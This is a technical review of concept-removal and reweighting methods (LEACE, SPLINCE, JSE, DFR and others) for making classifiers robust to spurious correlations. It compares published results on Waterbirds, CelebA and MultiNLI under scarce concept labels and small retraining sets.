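*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which keeps LEACE's zero-covariance condition, Pc = 0, and adds a second condition, Pb = b. Here P is the projection and b is the vector of covariances between the embedding and the task label. Among the projections that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the embeddings least. Estimating b requires only task labels, so the second condition needs no extra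 annotation.

| Method | What it estimates from concept labels | Uses task labels to choose the projection |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | a new classifier in each round, and when to stop | no |
| RLACE | a projection that defeats a concept classifier | no |
| LEACE | covariance between embedding and concept | no |
| JSE | concept directions, and test results that weight groups equally | yes |
| SPLINCE | covariance between embedding and concept | yes |

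The SPLINCE paper also proves that the second condition often makes no difference. If two projections delete the same directions, refitting the last layer without regularisation gives the same predictions for both, provided the training loss has a unique minimum. This is because an invertible linear map turns one set of projected embeddings into the other, and the last layer can absorb that map. LEACE and SPLINCE both delete only the direction c, so after such a refit, errors in estimating c from the concept labels affect both methods equally, and preserving b doesn't help.

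The choice does matter when the refit includes a penalty on large coefficients, or when there is no refit. Holstege and colleagues tested the first case by removing gender from a classifier of professors' biographies and language from a classifier of toxic comments. As the correlation grew, SPLINCE had higher average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE.

They tested the second case on language models, where refitting the last layer is often impractical. They aimed to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-point increase in a profession's factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. The factor was 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE, so SPLINCE strengthened the factual association. Both methods reduced the corresponding factor for stereotypes from 3.6 to about 0.8.

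When b and c are nearly parallel, deleting one while keeping the other requires large changes to the embedding. Small errors in c then have larger effects, so SPLINCE is harder to use when the correlation is strong and concept labels are few.

### A simulation with known directions

Nobody knows the true concept direction in a real network, so in the JSE paper, Holstege and colleagues simulated embeddings with 20 normally distributed coordinates. The first, s, determines the concept label, the second, t, determines the task label, and the other 18 are noise. The correlation between s and t is ρ in the training data and zero in the test data. The labels are partly random, so even a classifier that uses only t is right about 84% of the time. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over 100 runs.

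| Method | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSE | 82.0 | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.3 |
| Ordinary training | 81.9 | 80.7 | 76.0 | 68.4 |
| RLACE | 81.2 | 71.4 | 55.9 | 52.3 |
| LEACE | 81.8 | 68.6 | 54.0 | 51.0 |
| INLP | 81.7 | 61.4 | 48.6 | 47.1 |

Without a correlation, all methods perform about equally, but at ρ = 0.8 the three older removal methods do far worse than no correction.

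Entanglement explains nearly all of LEACE's loss. Because s and t are correlated, the concept label has covariance with both, and c points along (1, ρ) in these two coordinates. After LEACE deletes that direction, only the combination t − ρs remains of s and t, so the new last layer has to use the spurious feature with the opposite sign. With unlimited training data and ρ = 0.8, a classifier based on t − 0.8s would be right about 92% of the time when the task and concept labels differ, but only about 55% when they agree. The simulated accuracies were 92% and 56%. More concept labels would hardly improve these accuracies, and SPLINCE with an unregularised refit would end up with the same combination.

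INLP fails differently. With enough data, its first classifier finds s almost exactly, because a logistic regression trained on both features learns that the concept label depends only on s. After s is removed, t still predicts the concept label correctly about 74% of the time at ρ = 0.8. INLP treats this correlation as a remaining trace of the concept and removes t too, which leaves nothing to predict the task from.

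Holstege and colleagues also varied the size of the training set. INLP got worse with more data, because its stopping test is more likely to detect the link between t and the concept label in a larger sample. At ρ = 0.1, for example, t predicts the concept label about 53% of the time. In a sample of 400, the standard error of an accuracy is 2.5 points, so the test would usually miss this link and INLP would stop before deleting t. In a sample of 10,000, the standard error is only 0.5 points, and INLP would usually delete t.

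JSE showed the opposite pattern and lost accuracy when the sample was small and the correlation strong. It needs examples in which s and t differ to separate them, and the variance of s − t is only 2(1 − ρ). In a linear regression, the variance of the estimate along this direction is proportional to 1/[n(1 − ρ)]. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 therefore increases this variance as much as discarding nine out of ten labels. A strong correlation thus affects JSE mainly by increasing sampling noise, which more labels can reduce.

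The simulation suits JSE because the true directions are perpendicular, as the method assumes. When Holstege and colleagues set the angle to 75°, JSE did slightly worse but still beat the other removal methods. The simulation is also a poor model of why ordinary training fails. Its task label depends only on t, so a classifier trained to completion on unlimited data would ignore s. The drop to 76.0% therefore comes from limited data and incomplete training, whereas a real network may keep using the background even without those limits.

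### Benchmark results with full labels

Holstege and colleagues then tested the methods on real embeddings with concept labels for all training images. They rebuilt Waterbirds so that bird and background matched in 90% of the 4,775 training images and half of the test images. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on these training images, reduced its embedding to 300 dimensions, removed the concept and refitted the last layer. The table shows test accuracy (%), averaged over five runs.

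| Method | Worst group | All images | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSE | 87.8 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 89.6 |
| Ordinary training | 72.4 | 86.7 | 98.4 | 72.9 |
| INLP | 71.8 | 82.0 | 71.8 | 92.7 |
| LEACE | 61.1 | 78.5 | 61.1 | 95.4 |
| RLACE | 57.4 | 77.5 | 57.4 | 96.1 |

The worst group after INLP, LEACE or RLACE is landbirds on land, the most common group in training. Accuracy on waterbirds on land, a minority group, is higher than before removal. The simulation showed the same reversal, which suggests that these classifiers also use the background with the opposite sign.

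When the share of matching images rose to 95%, JSE's worst-group accuracy fell to 83.3%. Holstege and colleagues suspect sampling noise caused the drop, since only about 240 training images break the correlation at that share. The result also depends on labels outside the training set, because they chose the settings using a labelled validation set of 1,199 images.

JSE's advantage depends on the dataset. On a 4,500-image version of CelebA with a 90% match, its worst-group accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 55.3% for ordinary training and 57 to 60% for INLP, LEACE and RLACE. On MultiNLI, with exclamation marks as the spurious concept, LEACE reached 67.6%, JSE 63.4% and ordinary training 49.7%. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning the language model BERT makes the task and concept directions overlap, which would violate JSE's assumption.

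A second MultiNLI experiment measured how much the removal methods lowered accuracy unnecessarily. The researchers fine-tuned BERT only on sentence pairs without the exclamation marks, so it could not learn to rely on them, and a perfect removal method would leave its accuracy unchanged. JSE did so, while the other methods lowered accuracy, and the drop grew with the correlation in the data used to fit those methods.

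The older methods can do even more harm to a network that never trained on the task. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, applied them to a ResNet-50 trained only on general photographs. On Waterbirds, INLP lowered worst-group accuracy from 56.5% to 27.9%, RLACE to 14.6%, and LEACE and SPLINCE both to 13.7%. LEACE and SPLINCE also scored the same on two of the three text datasets, as the theorem predicts for a refit without regularisation. On a dataset of tweets, however, all four methods raised worst-group accuracy, from 39.2% to between 50 and 52%.

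Pont and Garth also tried to reduce entanglement before removing the concept. They measured entanglement as the relative drop in a linear model's ability to predict the task after LEACE removes the concept. They then trained a transformation of the embeddings to make this drop small while keeping the task predictable. With the transformed embeddings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 74.5% for LEACE and 66.0% for INLP.

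The same removal methods worked far better after the transformation, which is strong evidence that entanglement, rather than a shortage of labels, caused most of the loss. But training the transformation also requires concept labels, and may require more than estimating a single direction does. The main experiments varied the correlation and the balance of the task labels, not the number of concept labels. There is at least some evidence for JSE at small budgets, since it did slightly better on average than group-weighted retraining with 500 labels.

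### Concept labels without matching images

Sometimes researchers have labels but don't know which example each one belongs to. They might know, for example, how many photographs in a collection have a water background but not which ones. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023) introduces AMSAL, a method for this case. AMSAL alternates between assigning the available labels to the embeddings and finding projections that bring embeddings and labels into a shared space. It then uses the resulting projections to erase the concept.

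Shao and colleagues tested AMSAL on tweets with several protected attributes, on professional biographies and on four bias benchmarks. It often reduced the bias, but was less effective when the task and the concept were strongly entangled.

Waterbirds shows why this case is hard. Its training set has 1,241 images with a water background and 1,113 images of waterbirds. A list of 1,241 "water" and 3,554 "land" labels fits a division by background exactly and a division by bird almost as well. If the bird stands out more clearly in the embedding, the assignment step could sort the images by bird, and the method would remove the information needed to classify them. Even a few labels paired with minority images could help, because a "land" label on a waterbird image fits the division by background but not the division by bird.

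## Experiments that cut the number of training labels

The most direct comparison of the two families with few labels is in an appendix to the JSE paper. Holstege and colleagues gave JSE and three reweighting methods the same 1,500, 1,000 or 500 concept labels. As a baseline, they also compared the methods with every training image labelled.

### The baseline with full labels

Every method started from the same fine-tuned network and changed only its last layer. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%), averaged over five runs. The match rate is the share of training images in which the task label and the concept agree, so 50% means no correlation.

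| Method | Waterbirds, 50% | Waterbirds, 90% | Waterbirds, 95% | CelebA, 50% | CelebA, 90% | CelebA, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSE | 87.6 | 87.8 | 83.3 | 80.9 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Group-weighted training | 87.3 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 80.9 | 77.9 | 76.2 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 85.9 | 85.1 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 69.4 |
| Subsampling | 87.9 | 78.3 | 75.4 | 81.3 | 75.5 | 74.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.0 | 74.9 | 62.7 | 72.6 | 63.4 | 50.2 |

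Without a correlation, the four methods that train on concept labels are within about a point of each other. On Waterbirds, JSE and group-weighted training are level at a 90% match rate. At 95%, group-weighted training leads by 3.1 points, but with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.5 points, the difference could be due to chance. Its lead on CelebA is larger, at 3.6 points for a 90% match rate and 5.1 for 95%. On MultiNLI at 90%, it reaches 68.8%, compared with 63.4% for JSE. So with plentiful labels and a strong correlation, JSE at best matches simple group weighting.

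The simulation with known directions is the exception. At a correlation of 0.9, JSE reached 80.3%, subsampling 74.3%, group-weighted training 73.9% and group DRO 68.4%. Holstege and colleagues explain that reweighting balances the concept labels, whereas JSE removes the spurious feature itself, and in the simulation the label is only a noisy version of that feature. Examples with task label 0 and concept label 1 are rare, so they get a large weight, and most have a high value of the spurious feature. The weighted classifier therefore treats a high value as evidence for task label 0. Consistent with this explanation, group-weighted training did worst on the groups where the two labels agree. More concept labels would not help, because the effect persists with unlimited data.

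Holstege and colleagues also tested JSE on CelebA with two spurious concepts, sex and glasses, which together with hair colour give eight groups. JSE estimates the directions for each concept in turn and removes both. Reweighting needs examples of every combination of labels, but the results give no sign that eight groups were too many for it. Over the four combinations of hair colour and sex, worst-group accuracy was 78.7% for JSE and 79.4% for group-weighted training. Over hair colour and glasses, it was 69.0% for JSE and 78.7% for group-weighted training, though this comparison is imprecise because the test set has only 30 blond people with glasses.

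### Results with 1,500, 1,000 and 500 labels

For the budget test, Holstege and colleagues drew labelled subsets with the same match rate as the full training set and repeated the test at several match rates. They measured accuracy on test sets with a 50% match rate and averaged the results over five runs. They left out Just Train Twice, which uses no concept labels for training.

JSE used the labelled images only to find the concept's directions and fitted its last layer on the full training set. The reweighting methods fitted their last layers on the labelled images alone.

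Holstege and colleagues plotted the results and described how the methods ranked:

| Dataset | Concept labels | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,500 | JSE highest | no stated leader |
| Waterbirds | 1,000 and 500 | JSE highest | JSE slightly above group-weighted training |
| CelebA | 1,500 and 1,000 | JSE similar to group DRO or slightly above it | group-weighted training and subsampling above JSE and group DRO |
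| CelebA | 500 | JSE above group-weighted training and subsampling | JSE above group-weighted training and subsampling |

The CelebA results are more informative because the ranking of reweighting and JSE reverses as labels become scarce. Reweighting does better on the worst group with full labels and with 1,000, but JSE does better with 500. However, worst-group accuracy varied a lot between runs. The CelebA test set also has only 500 images per group, so a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, not counting variation between trained networks. The reversal is plausible, but five runs are weak evidence for the exact number of labels at which it happens.

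### Why scarcity hurts reweighting more

The group sizes explain much of the reversal. Half the people in this version of CelebA are blond, so at a 90% match rate each of the two minority groups makes up 5% of the images. The table shows the data each method has for fitting the last layer. The effective sample size is calculated for group-weighted training with equal total weight per group.

| Concept labels | Images per minority group | Left after subsampling | Effective sample size, group-weighted | Images for JSE's last layer |
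|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 (all) | 225 | 900 | 1,620 | 4,500 |
| 1,500 | 75 | 300 | 540 | 4,500 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 360 | 4,500 |
| 500 | 25 | 100 | 180 | 4,500 |

With 300-dimensional embeddings, the last layer has 301 coefficients. With 500 labels, subsampling fits them on 100 images, and group-weighted training fits them on the equivalent of 180. At a 95% match rate, these image counts fall to about 50 and 95.

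Having few labels also hurts JSE, because 500 labels give only a rough estimate of a direction in 300 dimensions. If JSE misses part of the concept, the new last layer can use what remains. The classifier then behaves more like an ordinarily trained one, which does badly on the worst group but is still fairly accurate overall. A last layer fitted on too few images can instead lose accuracy on every group. This difference may be why JSE's lead on Waterbirds was clearer in overall accuracy than in worst-group accuracy.

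### Whether the comparison is fair

JSE's advantage could come from the way it corrects the embedding or from the extra images. To separate these explanations, one could fit JSE's last layer on the labelled images only, or let the reweighting methods use the unlabelled images too. Holstege and colleagues tested neither variant.

Reweighting can use the remaining images if a model first estimates their concept labels, as in *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022). *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (2021) tested estimated labels, or pseudo-labels, on face photographs with a fairness method called MFD. With 25% of the group labels, training on the labelled images alone gave 78.7% accuracy, while training on all images with pseudo-labels gave 80.5%. With 10% of the labels, pseudo-labels gave 79.2%, compared with 81.1% when every label was available.

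The extra images did less to reduce the disparity between groups. In one comparison in the same paper, cutting the known labels from 80% to 10% raised the disparity from 26.3 to 36.0 for training on the labelled part, and from 25.8 to 35.8 with pseudo-labels. It rose only from 24.5 to 27.3 with CGL, a method that keeps high-confidence pseudo-labels and replaces the rest with random ones. Unlabelled images can therefore improve accuracy without reducing disparity, so higher overall accuracy with JSE is weak evidence that it removes the concept better.

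Pseudo-labels are not the only option. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, fit the last layer on images without concept labels and use the labelled images to decide how much each of them should count. Their method, GSR, works as follows:

1. Set aside part of the training set, for example a tenth, and train the network on the rest.
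2. Fit the last layer on the images set aside, using their current weights and a penalty on large coefficients.
3. For each of these images, estimate how a slightly larger weight would change the loss of each group in the labelled set.
4. Raise the weights of images that would reduce the loss, giving priority to the groups with the highest loss, and return to step 2.

The estimate in step 3 is an *influence function*, −gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, where g is the gradient of a labelled group's loss, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on image i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means that extra weight on image i would lower that group's loss. H accounts for how the whole last layer readjusts when one image's weight changes. With a simplified version that omits H, worst-group accuracy averaged over the four benchmarks fell from 82.5% to 79.4%.

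Deep Feature Reweighting, which fits the last layer on the labelled examples, averaged 81.5% with the same labels. Most of GSR's advantage came from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.5% and Deep Feature Reweighting scored 74.7%. The two tied on Waterbirds at 92.9%, and GSR was 1.3 points behind on CelebA. So using unlabelled examples helped reweighting only modestly when the labelled set was large. The benefit could be greater with 500 labels, but Qiao and colleagues did not vary the number of labels.

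On Waterbirds, GSR used 1,199 concept labels, half to set the weights and half for model selection. These labels come from the standard validation set, which has 133 waterbirds on land. The middle budget in the JSE experiment is close in size, but 1,000 labels drawn at a 95% match rate include only about 12 waterbirds on land. GSR's 92.9% therefore does not show what it would achieve on the JSE budget.

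The settings may also have put reweighting at a disadvantage. Holstege and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for ordinary training and reused them for group-weighted training and subsampling. They chose these settings at a 90% match rate and kept them at the others. They reduced the batch size from 128 to 64 for the small labelled sets, but list only one learning rate and weight decay per method and dataset. A last layer fitted on 100 images probably needs stronger weight decay than one fitted on 4,500.

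Small datasets also mean fewer training steps. With 100 images and a batch size of 64, one pass through the data takes two steps. If the 50-pass limit for ordinary training also applied to subsampling, its last layer got at most 100 steps, while JSE's could get 1,800 or more. Some of the drop in performance that seems to come from scarce labels could then come from stopping training too soon.

The team's later paper on importance weighting supports this suspicion. There, Holstege and colleagues fitted the last layer with a standard logistic regression solver and chose the penalty by worst-group validation accuracy. On the original Waterbirds training set, subsampling kept 224 images and reached 81.9%, only 0.6 points below group-weighted training. In the JSE paper, subsampling at a 95% match rate kept about as many images, assuming waterbirds had their usual share, but trailed group-weighted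 training by 11 points. The two studies differ in other ways, including the size of the embedding, but the number of images alone can hardly explain why the gap was so much larger in the JSE paper.

The actual label budgets are uncertain because Holstege and colleagues do not say whether the 1,500, 1,000 or 500 labels include those in the validation sets, which have 1,199 images for Waterbirds and 2,000 for CelebA. If the validation labels were extra and covered every image, the smallest budget was 1,699 labels for Waterbirds and 2,500 for CelebA. This matters most for JSE, which normally uses labelled validation images to select which directions to remove. If it did so here, the smallest budget included two to four times as many labels for selecting directions as for estimating them. The reweighting methods used validation labels at most to choose settings, although they could have trained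 on them too.

The experiment suggests that, with 500 labels, finding the concept and then training on all the images can work better than training only on the labelled ones. It does not establish that concept removal needs fewer labels than a reweighting method that also uses all the images.

### Shrinking CelebA

In the importance-weighting paper, Holstege and colleagues tested a different kind of scarcity by reducing the number of images while keeping the labels on those that remained. They refit the last layer on only a fraction of CelebA, cutting the training and validation sets in the same proportion. At each size, they compared standard group weights with weights learned on the validation set, averaging over five runs.

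Learned weights helped most at about 10% of the data, or about 16,300 training images, including 139 of blond men. At that size, the effective sample size with equal group weights is about 2,000, roughly the number of embedding dimensions, so sampling noise is substantial and adjusting the weights can help more.

By the same argument, the gain should be even larger at 5%, but it shrank. Holstege and colleagues suspect overfitting to the small validation set, where only about nine of 993 images show blond men. These images carry a quarter of the weight in the validation loss, so each counts for almost 3%, and a single unusual photograph can noticeably shift the learned weights.

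Even the 5% version has more than 8,000 labelled training images, over five times the largest budget in the JSE comparison. The test shows that the best weights change with sample size even when there are far more than 500 labels. It also shows that labels are worth reserving for validation, because when the whole labelled set shrinks, a method that learns its weights can run short of validation labels before training labels.

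### Other label curves

Fairness research provides more curves because it often involves the same problem, with a sensitive attribute such as sex as the concept. It usually measures the gap between groups instead of worst-group accuracy. Most of these studies also use the known labels to estimate the missing ones, so their curves reflect both label scarcity and the quality of the estimates.

The decline with fewer labels is clearest in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026). Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic images, in this case ten per class. The experiment kept the group labels of 75%, 50%, 25%, 10% or 5% of the training images. All images were then clustered by their pixels, and each unlabelled image was given the most common known label in its cluster. As labels became fewer, accuracy fell and the gap between groups grew,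 especially below 25%. Even with 5% of the labels, the distilled set gave less biased results than ordinary distillation.

*Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) found almost no such decline. It trained a model to estimate the sensitive attribute from part of Adult, a set of 48,842 census records. As that part shrank from 20% to 3% of the records, accuracy dropped slightly and fairness stayed the same. But 3% of Adult is about 1,465 records, close to the largest budget in the JSE experiment, so the test did not cover that experiment's smaller budgets.

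*Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) leaves the trained classifier unchanged and multiplies each class's score by a factor chosen on validation data. One version uses different factors for different concept values, so it needs a second model to estimate the concept in each test image. In an experiment that varied the number of labelled examples for this second model, very few, relative to the training set, were enough for high robust accuracy. The paper attributes this to spurious concepts being easy to learn, which is also why networks pick them up.

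That argument applies less well to concept removal. A model that predicts the background can use some features of the bird and still be right about most images, whereas JSE has to separate background features from bird features. A few hundred labels could therefore be enough to predict a concept accurately but too few to remove it cleanly.

The number of minority examples can greatly affect accuracy, even when the number of labels does not vary. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports results on BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which age correlates with gender. When the share of training images that break the correlation rose from 0.5% to 5%, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.0% to 95.9% for the paper's own method and from 83.2% to 92.8% for a competitor, PRISM. On BAR, a set of photographs of actions in typical settings, an increase from 1% to 5% raised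 the accuracy of the paper's method only from 83.1% to 84.5%. The benefit of more minority examples therefore varies widely between datasets, and a curve measured on one dataset is a poor guide to how many labels another will need.

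## Experiments on small and unbalanced retraining sets

Last-layer retraining needs concept labels only on a held-out set, which can be far smaller than the training set. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), for example, fits its last layer on a few hundred images. However, finding those images can take thousands of labels, because minority examples are rare.

### How Deep Feature Reweighting works

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced the method:

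1. Train a network in the ordinary way, without concept labels.
2. From a group-labelled validation set, keep every example in the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each other group.
3. Compute the embeddings of these examples and fit a new last layer on them by logistic regression. An ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, sets many coefficients to zero.
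4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for ten random draws and average the coefficients.

Kirichenko and colleagues choose the penalty strength by fitting the last layer on half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit on the whole validation set. LaBonte and colleagues keep the two halves separate, so their retraining sets are half as large.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. These results are within three points of Group DRO's, although Group DRO needs concept labels for the whole training set as well.

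The idea behind DFR is that ordinary training already learns the features of the bird, but the last layer gives the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by showing trained networks the same birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% with normal backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones. Another network, trained without any minority images, got 38.4% with normal backgrounds and 94% with grey ones. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds got 95.5% on the grey test images, so the first two had learned the birds almost as well as it had. A follow-up study, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), found that features from ordinary training are highly competitive with those from group DRO.

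These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. Without that pretraining, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds but still 85.0% on CelebA, which has a far larger training set. Labels for the last layer can't make up for a training set that is too small for the network to learn the task features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that DFR improved worst-group accuracy on images of skin lesions from 64.4% to 85.8%, but the new last layer may still use some spurious features.

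### Labels paid for and labels used

The smallest group determines how many labelled examples a balanced retraining set can include. The table shows what half of each validation set yields.

| Dataset | Examples labelled | In the smallest group | In one balanced set | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 600 | about 66 | about 265 | 44% |
| CelebA | 9,934 | 92 | 368 | 4% |
| CivilComments | 22,590 | about 1,055 | about 4,220 | 19% |
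| MultiNLI | 41,231 | about 306 | about 1,840 | 4% |

DFR fits on only 368 CelebA images but needs 19,867 labels in total. Those 368 images are drawn from one labeled half of the data, and the other half, used for selection, needs as many labels as the first.

Averaging over ten draws uses more of the labels, because each draw combines the same blond men with a new sample from the other groups. With the full CelebA validation set, ten draws include about 4,900 different images. Averaging three fits raised the result on CelebA from 85% to 88.6%, and further fits added little.

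LaBonte and colleagues kept all the labelled images and sampled evenly from the groups during training. On CelebA, this gave 87.0%, compared with 88.1% for a single balanced subset. On the other three datasets, sampling scored 0.8 to 2.6 points higher than the subset. Discarding 96% of the labelled CelebA images thus caused no measurable loss of accuracy, which suggests that the number of blond men limits accuracy far more than the number of labels. Kirichenko and colleagues found a much larger gap on CelebA, with 67.7% for balanced sampling and 88.3% for DFR. However, their sampling version also lacked DFR's ℓ1 penalty and averaging, so the gap may not come from the sampling.

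Hair colour is the task label and is already known, so an annotator could avoid much of the waste by recording sex only for the blond people in half the CelebA validation set, of whom there are about 1,528. This would find nearly all the blond men in that half. Another 200 labels on non-blond people would supply enough men and women for the remaining groups. A balanced set of the same size would then need about 1,700 labels instead of 9,934.

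### The size of the retraining set

Kirichenko and colleagues directly varied the size of the retraining set only on ImageNet-9, a nine-class dataset with 45,000 training images. They refitted the last layer on subsets of a version of the dataset in which every object has a randomly chosen background. This made the classifier less dependent on backgrounds. But random backgrounds break the correlation between background and class without any annotation, so the experiment is weak evidence about how many labels a method needs.

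Two versions of DFR in the same paper allow a rougher but more relevant comparison. One takes the retraining set from the validation data, as described above. The other takes it from the training data and excludes the minority groups when training the network, so their images are not used until retraining.

| Dataset | Source of retraining set | Images per group | Images in total | Worst-group accuracy |
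|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | training data | 56 | 224 | 89.9% |
| Waterbirds | validation data | 133 | 532 | 92.9% |
| CelebA | validation data | 182 | 728 | 88.3% |
| CelebA | training data | 1,387 | 5,548 | 89.0% |

On Waterbirds, accuracy was 3 points higher with a retraining set more than twice as large. On CelebA, it was only 0.7 points higher with a set nearly eight times as large, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Accuracy therefore seems to level off at a few hundred balanced images. However, the two versions also used different networks, and both used a fully labelled validation set to choose settings.

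On CelebA, retraining worked better when the images were new to the network. When the network had already trained on the minority images, the 5,548-image set gave only 80.7%, less than 728 labeled images that were new to it. A network's embeddings of minority images it has trained on can differ from its embeddings of new ones, so a last layer fitted on the former may not suit the latter. On Waterbirds, it made almost no difference whether the network had seen the minority images.

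Retraining on a small set also depends on constraining the fit tightly. On Waterbirds, DFR retrains the last layer on 532 images with 2,048 embedding dimensions, and removing the ℓ1 penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7%. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained all layers from scratch on the balanced validation images, worst-group accuracy fell to 35.6%. The likely reason, according to *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), is that the last layer needs less data because it has several orders of magnitude fewer parameters than the whole network.

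The form of the penalty can also favour the spurious concept. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse a penalty on squared coefficients. Let λⱼ be the variance of the embeddings along their j-th main direction, and let vⱼ be the coefficient on that direction after rescaling it to variance 1. The usual penalty is then proportional to

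Σ vⱼ²/λⱼ

The penalty is smaller for directions with a large variance, and spurious features often lie along these directions. *Whitening* rotates and rescales the embeddings so that every direction has variance 1. This changes the penalty to Σ vⱼ², which no longer favors high-variance directions. Whitening requires no concept labels.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a class-balanced last layer by 13.5 points and also improved DFR. It made no significant difference to DFR on CelebA or MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that DFR already relied less on high-variance directions on those two datasets. They gave DFR the full labelled validation set in this comparison, so the gain on Waterbirds doesn't show that whitening can replace missing labels.

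Balancing the groups may be impossible with only a few labels. LaBonte and colleagues cut DFR's labelled retraining data to as little as 1%, which left six images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. A random sample of 99 CelebA images contains about one blond man. DFR lost more accuracy than their own method (described below) lost when they cut its selection labels to 1%.

Stromberg and colleagues tested how to weight such small samples, though for rare classes rather than groups. They refitted last layers on 20 to 1,000 CelebA images, to recognise straight hair, and on up to 90 images of aeroplanes and trucks. Their theory recommends a minority weight of

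r + (r − 1) d/(2m − d)

where r is the size of the majority class divided by that of the minority class, m is the number of minority examples and d is the effective number of embedding dimensions. Aeroplanes made up 9% of the second dataset, and d was 2. With plentiful data, the recommended weight is about 10, but with 20 images it is 21.5. In the experiments, the best weight did grow as the retraining set shrank. The larger weight made the accuracies of the two classes more equal, but the results at 20 images were noisy because each sample had only one or two aeroplanes.

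### The share of minority examples

A retraining set can also be large enough but unbalanced. LaBonte and colleagues started with equal groups and replaced part of the worst group with examples of the same class that follow the spurious correlation. On CelebA, the balanced set had 92 people in each group. When they kept only 25% of the blond men, the set had 23 blond men and 161 blond women, while the two non-blond groups stayed at 92. The total size and class balance therefore stayed the same.

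The table shows worst-group accuracy (%), averaged over three runs. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, where two groups do similarly badly, the researchers reduced both.

| Worst-group examples kept | Blond men | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2 | 53.5 | 61.1 | 75.3 | 67.3 |
| 12.5% | about 12 | 63.1 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 67.6 |
| 25% | 23 | 73.6 | 78.2 | 75.5 | 67.8 |
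| 50% | 46 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
| 75% | 69 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 76.1 | 68.0 |
| 100% | 92 | 90.4 | 88.7 | 76.1 | 68.3 |
| Ordinary training | – | 72.4 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 67.4 |

On CelebA, the first blond men added to the retraining set helped most. Going from 2 to 23 added 17 points, while the next 69 added 10.5. On Waterbirds, retraining with few minority images was worse than not retraining at all. A balanced set there had only about 33 images per group, so keeping 12.5% of each minority group left about four images in each. Accuracy on CivilComments hardly depended on the minority share, and retraining on MultiNLI added less than a point even with equal groups.

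LaBonte and colleagues state that the first 25% of worst-group data brings 67% of the possible gain, averaged over the four datasets. But the gains they list for each dataset average 56%, and range from 7% on Waterbirds to 95% on CivilComments. Because the gains vary so much between datasets, the average is a poor guide to how many minority examples to collect.

### Balancing only the classes

CelebA accuracy rose by 17 points even with two blond men in the retraining set, which suggests that balancing the classes does part of the work. This requires only task labels. LaBonte and colleagues therefore refitted the last layer on half the validation set, sampling equally from each class and ignoring the concept. On average, this reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without class balancing. The results by dataset are less even (%):

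| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, classes balanced | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Retraining, nothing balanced | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Retraining, classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| DFR, groups balanced | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

The Waterbirds result overstates how well the method that uses no concept labels works. The Waterbirds validation set already has balanced backgrounds within each class, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. When LaBonte and colleagues instead held out 5% of the training set for retraining, worst-group accuracy was 72.4%, no better than the 72.6% from ordinary training with balanced classes. CelebA's validation set has the same skew as its training data, and the method trailed DFR by 13 points there.

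Retraining on the same 5% split raised accuracy from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments, but lowered it from 67.4% to 64.4% on MultiNLI. LaBonte and colleagues called the gains a "free lunch" because retraining seemed to help without extra data or concept labels, even though the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the rest.

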